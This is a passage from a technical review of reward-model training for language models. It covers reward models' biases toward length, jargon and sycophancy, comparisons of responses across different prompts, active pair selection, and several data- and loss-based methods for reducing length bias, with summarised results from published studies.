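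GPT-4o answered each question and then rewrote its answer to strengthen the feature, for example by making it longer and changing nothing else. It then rewrote the result to remove the feature. Each test pair consists of the two rewrites, so that any side effects of rewriting appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The paper's authors judged the vagueness pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared these human judgements with those of four reward models trained on the Skywork collection. The models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, and people did in 33.7%. The models preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people did in 20.9%. The models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it at a similar rate. Average miscalibration, the share of pairs in which a model disagreed with the human majority, was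 39.4%.

The reward models and people disagreed on 40.6% of the pairs, even though they preferred sycophantic answers about equally often. Three language models used as judges chose the sycophantic version much more often than people did, roughly 75% to 85% of the time compared with about 50%.

The human majority is an unreliable standard for some features. The paper scores a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, after removing ties. Three people voting at random would average 75%. Agreement averaged 85.7% for vagueness, but only 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length. People clearly preferred shorter answers overall but didn't agree on which ones, so part of the models' miscalibration on length is probably due to noise in the votes.

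The researchers then looked for the source of the models' preferences in 2,500 Skywork training pairs. A response was chosen 65.5% of the time when it was the only structured one in its pair, and 54.4% of the time when it was the only one with jargon. The paper describes these preference labels as human, although Skywork's collection includes synthetic pairs.

Across the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The paper calls the features nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's, but the difference in sign matters more because people slightly disfavoured the features while the models favoured them.

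The training pairs only partly explain this. They were most clearly imbalanced on structure, but the models mostly agreed with people on structure. The correlation between length and the label in the training pairs was close to the correlation in people's judgements of the rewrites, and people usually preferred the shorter version. A simple count of the training labels therefore doesn't explain why the models favoured length. The preference may come from the rest of the collection, from the pretrained models or from other features that vary with length.

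To reduce these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected one. They left the chosen response unchanged, so the new pair taught the model to associate the feature with rejected responses. The paper's rule for length marks the longer response in every pair as having the feature, so it is unclear how any pair qualified. They trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, adding some Arena examples for structure and jargon. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

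| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

The models' agreement with people clearly improved for jargon and vagueness. For length, the models chose the longer version less often, but the data can't show whether agreement improved. Agreement may have worsened for structure and sycophancy. This would make sense, because the models hadn't favoured either feature more than people did, and the new pairs could only make them favour it less.

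Training on length, jargon and vagueness together reduced the length skew from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above the 33.7% for humans, and lowered RewardBench accuracy by about 0.9%. GPT-4o wrote both the training and test rewrites, so some of the improvement may be specific to how it pads text.

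## Experiments on comparing responses to the same prompt or to different prompts

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, an influential early project in preference learning, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and judged which showed better behaviour. The clips in each pair generally began in different states, because the method didn't assume that the researchers could reset a game or robot to any state they chose.

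Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that this "complicates the interpretation of human comparisons". One clip might show an upright robot stumbling while the other shows a fallen robot getting up skilfully. A contractor who picks the upright robot may be judging its position or its movement. Contractors could also say they couldn't compare two clips, and the researchers left those pairs out of the training data. Despite the ambiguity, between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback was enough to learn most of the tasks.

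Language-model projects probably moved to same-prompt comparisons for two reasons. A robot's actions determine which positions it reaches, so a reward for being upright can teach it to stand, but a language model answering a single prompt can't choose the prompt and learns nothing from a reward for receiving an easy one. Developers can also sample as many responses to one prompt as they like, which removes the obstacle that Christiano and colleagues faced. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers saw one excerpt from a book with four possible continuations, and InstructGPT's labellers also ranked responses to a shared prompt.

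### Why different prompts might give cleaner labels

Sun and colleagues found no theoretical reason to compare only responses to the same prompt, and argued that mixing prompts could improve the labels. Their argument assumes that every response has a true score, that these scores are comparable between prompts, and that annotators make fewer mistakes when the scores are further apart. In the simplest version,

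P(correct label) = σ(β · |score gap|)

where β is the annotator's skill. At β = 0 the annotator guesses, and as β grows the labels become perfect.

If a language model's responses to one prompt have normally distributed scores with variance s², the share of correct labels depends on β²s², where β is the annotators' skill. Increasing their skill therefore improves label accuracy as much as increasing the standard deviation of the scores by the same factor. In the paper, 67.5% of labels are correct when β²s² is 1, and 77.8% when it is 4.

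These percentages are too low for the stated set-up. The gap between two independent responses has variance 2s², as the paper's appendix shows, and averaging over such gaps gives about 72.5% and 83%. The printed figures match gaps with variances of 1 and 4. The error doesn't change the direction of the effect.

For two prompts with average scores μ₁ and μ₂ and variances s₁² and s₂², the gaps are distributed as follows:

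same prompt: mean 0, variance 2s₁² or 2s₂²

different prompts: mean μ₁ − μ₂, variance s₁² + s₂²

A difference between the two averages moves the gap away from zero, so large gaps become more common. With β = 1, variances of 1 and averages 2 points apart, the expected size of the gap rises from 1.13 to 2.10, and the share of correct labels rises from 72.5% to about 84%. Unequal variances help a little too. Sun and colleagues prove that, on average, labels for cross-prompt pairs are at least as accurate as labels for same-prompt pairs. The proof covers any symmetric, single-peaked distribution of scores, as long as accuracy rises with the gap at a diminishing rate.

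The theorem assumes that annotators are as skilled at comparing responses to different prompts as they are at comparing responses to the same prompt, which only an experiment with people can establish. It also counts correct labels regardless of which differences they reflect. If tablecloth replies usually score 2 points above sonnets, a correct label on a pair containing one of each may mostly reflect that gap, but best-of-n sampling requires ranking the tablecloth replies against each other.

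### Why an accurate label can be uninformative

The error bound in the same paper favours pairs that are close in score, and *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), the version published at a 2025 conference, repeats this advice. This seems to conflict with the argument for wider gaps, but a label that is accurate simply because the answer was obvious adds little to what the model could already predict.

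A one-feature example shows the trade-off. Suppose a response's score is its feature value times a weight w, whose true value is 1, and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. Fisher information measures how precisely we can estimate a parameter from data. For a pair with score gap d, one vote adds d² · p(1 − p) to the information about w, where p is the probability that the annotator prefers the better response.

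| Score gap d | Probability that the better response wins | p(1 − p) | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.235 | 0.06 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 4.0 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.28 |
| 6.0 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.09 |

Comparing two responses with the same feature value provides no information about that feature's weight, however many people vote. When the gap is 6, nearly everyone picks the same response, so the comparison provides little information. The most useful gap is about 2.4, so widening gaps from 1.13 to 2.10 should help, but widening gaps that are already large should not.

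The extra gap must also come from something the reward model should learn. Suppose two responses differ by one point in completeness, and a difference between their prompts adds four points in the same direction. The probability that the label favors the more complete response rises from 0.73 to 0.993, but the information the label provides about completeness falls from 0.20 to 0.007. Mixing prompts therefore makes this label more accurate but about thirty times less useful for ranking responses to the same prompt.

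### The simulated experiment

Sun and colleagues tested cross-prompt comparisons with three open language models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, and a fine-tuned version of each. The prompts came from the helpful and harmless parts of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, each with about 42,000 training prompts. Each model generated ten responses per training prompt.

The researchers used an existing reward model as the annotator. They added noise with the formula above, using β = 1, so its labels were often wrong when two scores were close. In the main comparison, they trained each new reward model on 40,000 labels. Each was a small model that took a Gemma 2B embedding of the prompt and response as input. For the cross-prompt condition, the researchers paired responses at random across the dataset.

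They evaluated each reward model by best-of-500 sampling on about 2,300 test prompts in each part. The model scored 500 responses to each prompt, and the reward model that had supplied the labels then scored the top-ranked one. Cross-prompt training gave better results on both datasets and with all six language models, and again in additional runs on prompts from HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. They call the improvement substantial but present it in charts without printed values.

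Two artificial conditions tested whether the size of the quality gap explained the improvement from mixing prompts. Each same-prompt pair contained the two middle-ranked responses out of ten in the "similar" condition, and the best and worst in the "diversified" condition. With similar pairs, same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model, and pairing the same responses across prompts helped a great deal. With diversified pairs, mixing prompts made little difference. Across all the conditions, mixing prompts helped more when same-prompt pairs had smaller gaps, as the information calculation would predict.

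Sun and colleagues add that random pairs had an average gap close to that of the similar pairs, so ordinary preference data may have the same weakness. This is hard to reconcile with their example of normally distributed scores. On average, the middle two of ten such scores are 0.25 standard deviations apart, a random pair 1.13, and the best and worst 3.08. Random pairs would then be more than four times as far apart as similar ones. The real scores may have been far from normal, but the claim needs checking on a developer's own data.

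The researchers also trained classifiers that take one response at a time and predict whether it won its comparison. These usually produced better reward models than the Bradley-Terry loss, which did better only when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. Cross-prompt pairs should suit such a classifier because each response's opponent is drawn from the whole dataset, which makes winning a more consistent sign of quality. In same-prompt data, a poor response can win because the other response to its prompt was worse.

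### Gaps within a prompt, and responses from different models

A developer can widen the gap between paired responses without changing the prompt. The diversified condition did this by ranking ten responses and keeping the best and worst, but the ranking came from the same reward model that supplied the labels. Sun and colleagues point out that building such pairs in practice requires already having a reward model. An imperfect one might still help avoid near-duplicates, and *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that labels for these can be noisy and expensive.

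The benefit may also depend on the size of the reward model. Sun and colleagues trained small networks on fixed numerical inputs, and in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* dissimilar pairs mainly helped the smallest reward model. The latter study measured similarity of text, which is only a rough guide to similarity of quality, so the two results don't directly conflict.

Extreme pairs have a drawback that may not show up in best-of-500 scores. The best and worst of ten responses probably differ in correctness, completeness, length and formatting at once. The label is reliable, but it doesn't indicate to the reward model which of these differences led to the preference. A pair with a smaller gap can isolate one difference if someone chooses it for that purpose.

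Drawing the two responses from different language models widens the gap, just as mixing prompts does. If one model's answers average 2 points above the other's, the share of correct labels in the Gaussian example again rises to about 84%. Both responses still answer the same question, so annotators don't have to compare tasks. Sun and colleagues didn't test this design, because they always sampled a prompt's responses from a single model.

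When paired responses come from different models, the reward model may learn to recognise the stronger model's style. If that model wins 80% of the pairs, style alone can reduce the loss from 0.69 to 0.50. PRISM's mixed-source pairs differed mainly in style, tone and refusals. Developers who mix sources should therefore include pairs from a single model, where the source can't predict the winner, and pairs in which the usually weaker model gave the better answer.

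### Can people make the same comparisons?

Unlike a person, the simulated annotator can always compare two replies by subtracting one score from the other. But if it was trained on same-prompt pairs, as most reward models are, human judgements don't determine how high its scores for one prompt should be relative to another, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the same-prompt comparisons unchanged. It might score every tablecloth reply above every sonnet for no good reason. The simulation would use that ordering as ground truth, and the new reward model would learn to reproduce it.

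The best-of-500 test is a partial safeguard because it compares responses to the same prompt, so these levels do not affect it. If the levels were pure noise, learning them would not have improved the choice among 500 responses. The annotating model's score differences between prompts must therefore have carried some information about its score differences within prompts. For example, if it favoured refusals, it would score a refusal of one harmful request above compliance with another, and the preference for refusals learned from that pair would also apply within a prompt. But this evidence concerns only one reward model's scores, and people might not compare the same responses as consistently.

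In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal and colleagues collected 2,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries and of helpful-assistant responses. Two annotators judged each comparison and could choose "equal". The researchers also collected judgements from ChatGPT. The table shows how often the judgements agreed.

| Task and judges | Same prompt | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, two people | 69% | 62% |
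| Summaries, people and ChatGPT | 63% | 60% |
| Helpfulness, two people | 70.1% | 68.8% |
| Helpfulness, people and ChatGPT | 72% | 71% |

The paper's text gives average human agreement on different-prompt comparisons as 68%, but the two figures in its table average 65.4%. The table is probably right, because its four human agreement figures average 67.5%, which matches the overall average the paper reports.

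Agreement fell in every row, although cleaner labels should have raised it. If the 2,000 comparisons were divided equally among the four human conditions, each difference has a standard error of about three percentage points. The seven-point fall on summaries is then unlikely to be due to chance, but the 1.3-point fall on helpfulness easily could be. Comparing summaries of two different posts requires reading both posts, which may explain the larger fall. The results cast doubt on the theorem's assumption that annotators are equally skilled at both tasks, but they don't disprove the theorem, because the true gaps are unknown.

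People could nevertheless make many cross-prompt judgements. When both responses had won their original comparisons, or both had lost, annotators picked a winner 71% of the time. In one example, a user asked why a dog was scratching, and the losing response suggested dry skin as a cause and a bath as a remedy. Another user asked for chili recipes, and the losing response claimed to have no cooking experience. An annotator preferred the advice about the dog because it at least answered the question. Same-prompt labels mark both responses as rejected, so they don't record that one was more useful.

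Some responses to different prompts make little sense to compare. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a response about cooking fried rice and one about stealing a neighbour's wifi. The first request calls for help and the second for refusal, so an annotator has to decide which standard matters more. The researchers suggest considering how similar the prompts are when choosing pairs.

### Training policies on cross-prompt preferences

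Bansal and colleagues also trained policies without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) depends on a cancellation that happens only when both responses share a prompt. Their alternative, joint preference optimisation (JPO), raises the joint probability of the chosen prompt and response relative to that of the rejected prompt and response. This joint probability includes the probability of the prompt, so the model can reduce its loss partly by raising the probability of the chosen prompt, which doesn't improve any answer.

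They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open language model, on labels from ChatGPT. ChatGPT then compared the policy's responses to 500 unseen prompts with reference responses from the dataset. JPO, trained on both kinds of comparison, had a win rate 5.2 percentage points higher than DPO's on summaries and 3.3 points higher on helpfulness. JPO was also trained on about twice as many preferences as DPO.

Another test on summaries removed that advantage by keeping the total number of preferences the same and making half of them cross-prompt. JPO won 71.9% of comparisons, 4.2 points more than DPO. With only cross-prompt preferences, it won 71.7%. These results are better evidence that cross-prompt preferences were useful, but they don't isolate the effect of pairing because the loss changed along with the data. ChatGPT also both labeled the training data and judged the results, so the gain may not carry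 over to human readers. On the broader AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, JPO's advantage was 1.8 points.

Relative Preference Optimization, which Yin and colleagues proposed in 2024, also mixes prompts but doesn't ask for new judgements. It contrasts the winning response to one prompt with the losing response to another and, as Sun and colleagues explain, uses the similarity of their embeddings to weight the contrast. The weighting matters because the original labels are a poor guide across unrelated prompts: annotators in Bansal and colleagues' study confirmed them only about half the time. (Borrowing a response from another prompt as an artificial bad answer is a different technique, because it pairs the response with a question that it wasn't written for.)

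### Choosing pairs as training proceeds

Random pairing wastes labels on comparisons that are too easy or too similar. Active selection uses the current reward model to choose which pairs annotators label next. Christiano and colleagues tried this in 2017 by training several reward models and choosing the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks, this gave worse results than random selection.

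Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, applied Fisher information instead. The reward model's final layer gives each response a list of features and combines them with fixed weights to produce a score. For a pair with feature difference x and predicted win probability p, one label adds the matrix

p(1 − p) · x xᵀ

to the information about the weights. This is the earlier one-feature formula extended to many features. Their rule, called D-optimality, looks for the batch of pairs whose combined matrix has the largest determinant. The determinant is large only if the batch provides information about every combination of features, so a thousand copies of one useful comparison would score badly.

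In principle, the rule should favour pairs that separate confounded features. Suppose one response in every pair labelled so far was longer and more complete than the other, with equal differences in the two features. The determinant is then zero, because the data can't distinguish a preference for length from a preference for completeness. Adding another such pair leaves it at zero, but adding a pair in which the more complete response is shorter makes it positive. This works only if the model's features represent the two qualities separately and someone has generated such a pair. Shen and colleagues didn't test the rule as a remedy for length bias.

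Their experiment used the three base models and two HH-RLHF datasets from the earlier study, again with a reward model as annotator. In each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, which gives 22,500 possible same-prompt pairs and more than 12 million cross-prompt pairs. They used each selection rule to select 125 to 1,000 pairs from a random sample of 20,000 candidates, and retrained the reward model after each round.

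Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules, including one that picks pairs predicted to be closest to 50:50 and one that picks the largest predicted score gaps. D-optimality and a variant that takes earlier labels into account did best, both at ranking 500 responses to a prompt and at picking the best one. Their results also varied less between runs. Smaller batches worked better for these two rules, presumably because the model's predictions were more up to date. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, describes this approach as more principled than heuristic rules. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the approach depends on good features.

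Cross-prompt candidates improved efficiency in most cases, and the 50:50 rule gained the most. The information formula suggests this is because evenly matched responses to the same prompt are often near-copies, which makes x close to zero. Equally good responses to different prompts can have very different features, so a vote between them provides more information.

The simulated labels limit this result as they did the earlier one. Shen and colleagues say that comparing responses across prompts requires a single reward scale that people actually use. Changing one word of a prompt without changing its meaning probably preserves that scale. For less closely related prompts, the reward might change so abruptly that what the model learns from one prompt is of little use for the other.

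### When each kind of comparison is informative

For best-of-n sampling or GRPO, same-prompt pairs are the safer default. Every label covers the kind of comparison the reward model will be used for, and the human evidence gives no reason to expect fewer mistakes from mixing prompts. If the responses are too alike, the developer can sample more of them and choose pairs with moderate predicted gaps before paying for labels. The developer can also draw responses from several language models, as long as the source of a response doesn't predict whether it wins.

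Cross-prompt pairs are necessary when the developer needs human judgements to determine how scores compare across prompts, for example to filter a dataset with one threshold. They are also useful when each prompt has only one response. Bansal and colleagues note that this can happen in languages with little data. If all the responses to a prompt are nearly identical, comparing them with responses to similar prompts may be more informative than making annotators choose among them. When both prompts come from the same domain, annotators can apply a common standard, and the domain can't predict the label.

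The evidence for replacing same-prompt pairs in general reward-model training is still weak. Both reward-model studies used simulated labels, and Bansal and colleagues' policies learned from ChatGPT. A developer could test this more directly by having annotators compare responses from the same pool, paired once within prompts and once across similar prompts, with equal annotation time for each. People would then judge the responses selected by the two reward models trained on these comparisons. Equal time is fairer than an equal number of labels because annotators must read two prompts for each cross-prompt comparison.

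## Experiments on controlling length through the data

Guessing that the longer response was preferred was already a useful rule on the preference datasets of 2023. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested it on three of them in *A Long Way to Go*. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. They took 100,000 comparisons from Stack, which pairs answers to technical questions by upvotes. RLCD has no human labels; instead, a language model writes the worse reply under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs".

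| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of picking the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The correlation is computed across eight responses to each prompt and then averaged over prompts, so shifts that depend only on the prompt can't affect it. WebGPT has the smallest imbalance in its labels but the strongest correlation in its reward model's scores.

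To find out why, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five epochs and recorded the score difference between the chosen and rejected response in every training pair. Most differences stayed near zero, so the models learned little from most pairs. The chosen response was usually the longer one in pairs that a model ordered correctly by a wide margin, and the shorter one in pairs it ordered wrongly by a wide margin. A few easy pairs can therefore teach a model to rely heavily on length if it can't find another pattern in the rest. In the linear length example, the model likewise put more weight on length when the measure of quality was poor.

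Reward doesn't rise with length for every kind of label. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, perhaps because a short refusal is often harmless.

### Training a policy on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train policies from fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama models. Average response length grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. When they compared only responses within the same 20-token length band, the reward gain was 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

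They next replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

score = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The score peaks at a target length of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The table shows how often each method's responses beat those of the starting model.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
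| Longest of eight samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The judges were language models simulating human annotators, and they may favour length themselves. Such a bias can't fully explain the results, because the longest of eight samples did worse than the length-trained policy on WebGPT and RLCD despite being longer. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy lengthened its answers by adding description. Without the penalty, the length formula's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

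On these datasets, the learned reward models therefore had little measurable advantage over a length target. The comparison used small models from 2023, although a 13-billion-parameter reward model was only slightly more accurate.

### Three changes to the training pairs

Singhal and colleagues tried to weaken the length rule by changing the data in three ways. Balancing discards pairs until longer and shorter responses win equally often at each length difference. Truncation keeps only the pairs about which an earlier reward model was least confident, roughly half of the data. Random pairing adds artificial pairs in which a response to the prompt beats one written for a different prompt.

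| Training data | WebGPT accuracy | WebGPT correlation | Stack accuracy | Stack correlation | RLCD accuracy | RLCD correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% | 0.72 | 70% | 0.55 | 80% | 0.67 |
| Balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | 61.9% | −0.09 | 73.1% | 0.62 |
| Truncated | 58.8% | 0.67 | 59.5% | 0.31 | 77.2% | 0.57 |
| Random pairs added | 62.5% | 0.35 | 72.6% | 0.37 | 80% | 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT, but the reward model was then less accurate than always picking the longer response. On Stack, the model still learned something useful from content. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation. This may be because other features, such as detail, still predicted the label and also made responses longer. Balancing which response wins doesn't break the link between detail and length.

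### Balancing in buckets

Zhipu AI used a similar control for ChatGLM, its chat service, whose reward-model data contained 221,866 comparisons. Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, call the method bucket-based length balancing. It has three steps:

1. Count the tokens in both responses and take the absolute difference.
2. Put pairs with similar differences into the same bucket.
3. Within each bucket, equalise the number of pairs that the longer response won and the number that the shorter one won.

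Suppose the longer response won in 70 of a dataset's 100 pairs. A developer could carry out the third step by randomly discarding pairs from the larger side of each bucket.

| Length difference | Longer won | Shorter won | Pairs kept | Pairs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 tokens | 22 | 18 | 36 | 4 |
| 50–149 tokens | 26 | 9 | 18 | 17 |
| 150 tokens or more | 22 | 3 | 6 | 19 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 60 | 40 |

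Randomly discarding 40 pairs in which the longer response won, without using buckets, would also leave 30 wins on each side. But the last row of differences would contain about nine wins for longer responses and three for shorter ones, so the reward model could still learn that a much longer response wins about three quarters of the time.

The method loses at least 40 pairs, because only 30 wins by shorter responses are available to match. It loses more if shorter responses win most pairs in some bucket. If the first bucket had 18 wins by longer responses and 22 by shorter ones, and the second had 30 and 5, the method would lose 48 pairs.

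Hou and colleagues note that narrower buckets reduce length bias more effectively. In the widest bucket above, the preferred response might be 400 tokens longer than the rejected one in some pairs and only 160 tokens shorter in others, so the reward model could still learn to favor length. But narrow buckets contain fewer pairs to match. If every bucket held a single pair, none would have a match and the method would discard the whole dataset.

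Balancing can also concentrate labelling mistakes. If two of the three wins by much shorter responses are annotator errors, those errors make up 8% of that bucket's labels before balancing and a third afterwards. Repeating the three pairs instead of discarding the others would keep all the data, but each of the three would appear about seven times, with the same risk of memorisation that OpenAI found when it shuffled pairs from its rankings.

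Hou and colleagues report that some bias remained in ChatGLM's reward model after these efforts. The model trained with their full pipeline won 15% more comparisons on Chinese tasks than the fine-tuned model it started from, but that gain reflects the whole pipeline and doesn't isolate the effect of balancing.

### Partial balancing with a temperature

A developer who doesn't want to lose 40% of the data can balance it partly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, divide the pairs into those where the chosen response is at least as long as the rejected one and those where it is shorter. If the two shares are f₊ and f₋, the share of the first group in the new sample is

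exp(f₊/τ) / [exp(f₊/τ) + exp(f₋/τ)]

where the temperature τ controls how far the sample moves towards an even split. For the same 100 pairs, f₊ is 0.7 and f₋ is 0.3.

| Temperature τ | Share won by the longer response | Largest sample without repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 88% | 79 |
| 0.47 | 70% | 100 |
| 1 | 60% | 75 |
| 2 | 55% | 67 |
| Very large | 50% | 60 |

At τ = 1, the developer loses 25 pairs instead of 40 and keeps some of the imbalance. A temperature below 0.47 makes the imbalance worse, so the developer has to check the resulting share. The method also doesn't account for the size of the length difference, a weakness that buckets correct.

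Zhang and colleagues combined this sampling with a length term in the loss:

loss = −ln σ(score of chosen − score of rejected − ρ · length difference)

They then subtracted the same term from the score difference when using the model. As printed, the two steps largely cancel. The loss fits the adjusted score difference to the labels, so a network that can represent length freely would reach the same adjusted scores as in ordinary training. The term can still matter in practice because it initially penalizes longer responses, and limited training may not undo that penalty.

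They used the resulting reward models to choose which pairs to train a policy on. A policy trained on 30% of their UltraFeedback data had a length-controlled win rate of 26.11% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 21.14% for one trained on all of it. Most of that gain could come from removing contradictory labels, which was the main purpose of the method. Performance fell when they removed both length controls together, and also when they set ρ to zero. The second result is some evidence that the length term helps, but neither result isolates the benefit of balanced sampling.

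### Putting the length requirement in the prompt

In 2025, Cai and colleagues proposed response-conditioned pairs, which add explicit length instructions to prompts. These pairs are meant to help the reward model distinguish a request for a certain length from a preference about content.

In the tablecloth example, "Use a hot wash" obeys the instruction "Answer in at most ten words" and breaks the instruction "Answer in at least 50 words". The same response should therefore score higher with the first instruction than with the second. A program can determine this label by counting words. Because the response is the same in both cases, its length can't explain the label. The pair is a cross-prompt comparison, but it has a clear common standard.

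Unlike balancing, this design discards no pairs. It also teaches the reward model that length can matter when the user asks for a particular length. Ordinary prompts rarely state a length, so whether the effect carries over to them needs a separate test.

### Controls in the loss or after training

Other methods change the reward model instead of the pairs. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) treated length as a confounder and tried to learn it separately from the preference. ODIN (2024) gives the reward model two output layers, or heads. Training encourages the first head's score to correlate with length and the second's not to. The developer then uses only the second head, which should measure quality.

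ODIN measures the link between reward scores and length by a Pearson correlation, which captures linear relationships. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found a nonlinear relationship. In its standard reward model, scores rose steadily up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly.

The method first trains an ordinary reward model, then trains a small network to predict that model's scores from length alone. Finally, it trains the reward model on the preference pairs again, with a penalty when its scores correlate with the small network's predictions. In this last stage, training alternates between the two networks every eight steps so that the small one can adapt to any new length pattern in the reward model's scores.

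Zhao and colleagues trained on 30,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH data and split the test pairs by which response was longer. They also tested a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount per token from an ordinary model's score.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, longer won | Qwen2.5-7B, shorter won | Gemma2-9B, longer won | Gemma2-9B, shorter won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
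| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| Bias fitting | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

Overall accuracy barely changed with Qwen and rose by about a point with Gemma, so the methods mainly changed which pairs the models got right. Similar accuracy on the two groups, which Zhao and colleagues treat as a sign of success, isn't quite the right target. Suppose the longer response is truly better in 60% of pairs and annotators record the wrong winner 10% of the time. The longer response then wins 58% of the labels, as in this test set. A perfect reward model would match 93% of the labels favoring the longer response but only 86% of those favoring the shorter one, because mistakes make up a larger share of the smaller group.

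The policies improved more clearly. When Zhao and colleagues used the Qwen reward models to pick the best of eight responses, bias fitting raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 68.3% to 72.6% and cut the average length from 148 to 125 tokens. ODIN reached 71.4% with an average of 115 tokens.

Post-hoc calibration needs no retraining. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the concern that biased scores can rank responses wrongly. As Zhao and colleagues describe the method, it fits a line to the scores of responses with similar lengths and treats the fitted value as the part of the score due to length. Suppose one reply scores 2.0 with a fitted value of 1.6, and a shorter reply scores 1.5 with a fitted value of 0.8. Subtracting the fitted values leaves 0.4 and 0.7, so the shorter reply now ranks first.

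If the fit includes responses to different prompts, score shifts that depend only on the prompt can distort the fitted line. For example, coding prompts might have both longer answers and an arbitrarily higher score level, and the method would then attribute that difference in level to length.

*One Bias After Another* tested another correction that is applied after training. It removes the part of the model's internal state that a simple classifier uses to detect the bias. In the paper's mathematics test, the correction closed the gaps without lowering baseline accuracy.

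### Length bias when chosen responses are shorter on average

Balancing assumes that length bias comes from an imbalance in the labels, but *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, December 2025) reports a case where it may not. Li, Cheng and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on about 80,000 Skywork pairs, and its scores on RM-Bench had a correlation of 0.533 with length. They describe the training data as having no explicit length preference and conclude that the ordinary loss itself makes models prone to learning such shortcuts.

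The evidence is a footnote reporting that the prompt and chosen response together averaged 622.86 tokens, while the prompt and rejected response averaged 707.24. Both totals include the same prompt, so chosen responses were about 84 tokens shorter on average.

Those averages don't show how often the longer response won. Suppose the chosen response is 100 tokens longer in 70 of 100 pairs and 515 tokens shorter in the other 30. The chosen response is then about 84 tokens shorter on average, yet picking the longer response is right 70% of the time. Longer responses could also win in one part of the collection and lose in another, which is a reason to balance within domains. Checking for either pattern requires the share of pairs in which the longer response won, broken down by length difference and by domain.

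The figures of 0.533 and 0.72 measure slightly different things, because Li and colleagues appear to pool responses to different prompts, whereas Singhal and colleagues compared responses within a prompt. A pooled correlation can be positive even if length has no effect within any prompt, because prompts that call for long answers have higher scores overall.

To reduce length bias, Li and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether the chosen response was longer, using the difference between the reward model's internal states for the two responses. They penalised the reward model for retaining information that helped the classifier. This method can detect nonlinear patterns, but the correlation between length and score fell only to 0.468. Length could still account for 22% of the variation in scores, down from 28%.

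Li and colleagues used PPO to train a Llama 3.1 policy with this reward model, and it averaged 66.2 across nine benchmarks, compared with 63.3 when they used Skywork's public reward model. Three benchmarks, covering instruction following, reading comprehension and trivia, account for nearly 90% of that difference. Such a small fall in correlation probably doesn't explain the whole gain, and the two reward models may differ in other ways.

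### When the longer response is better

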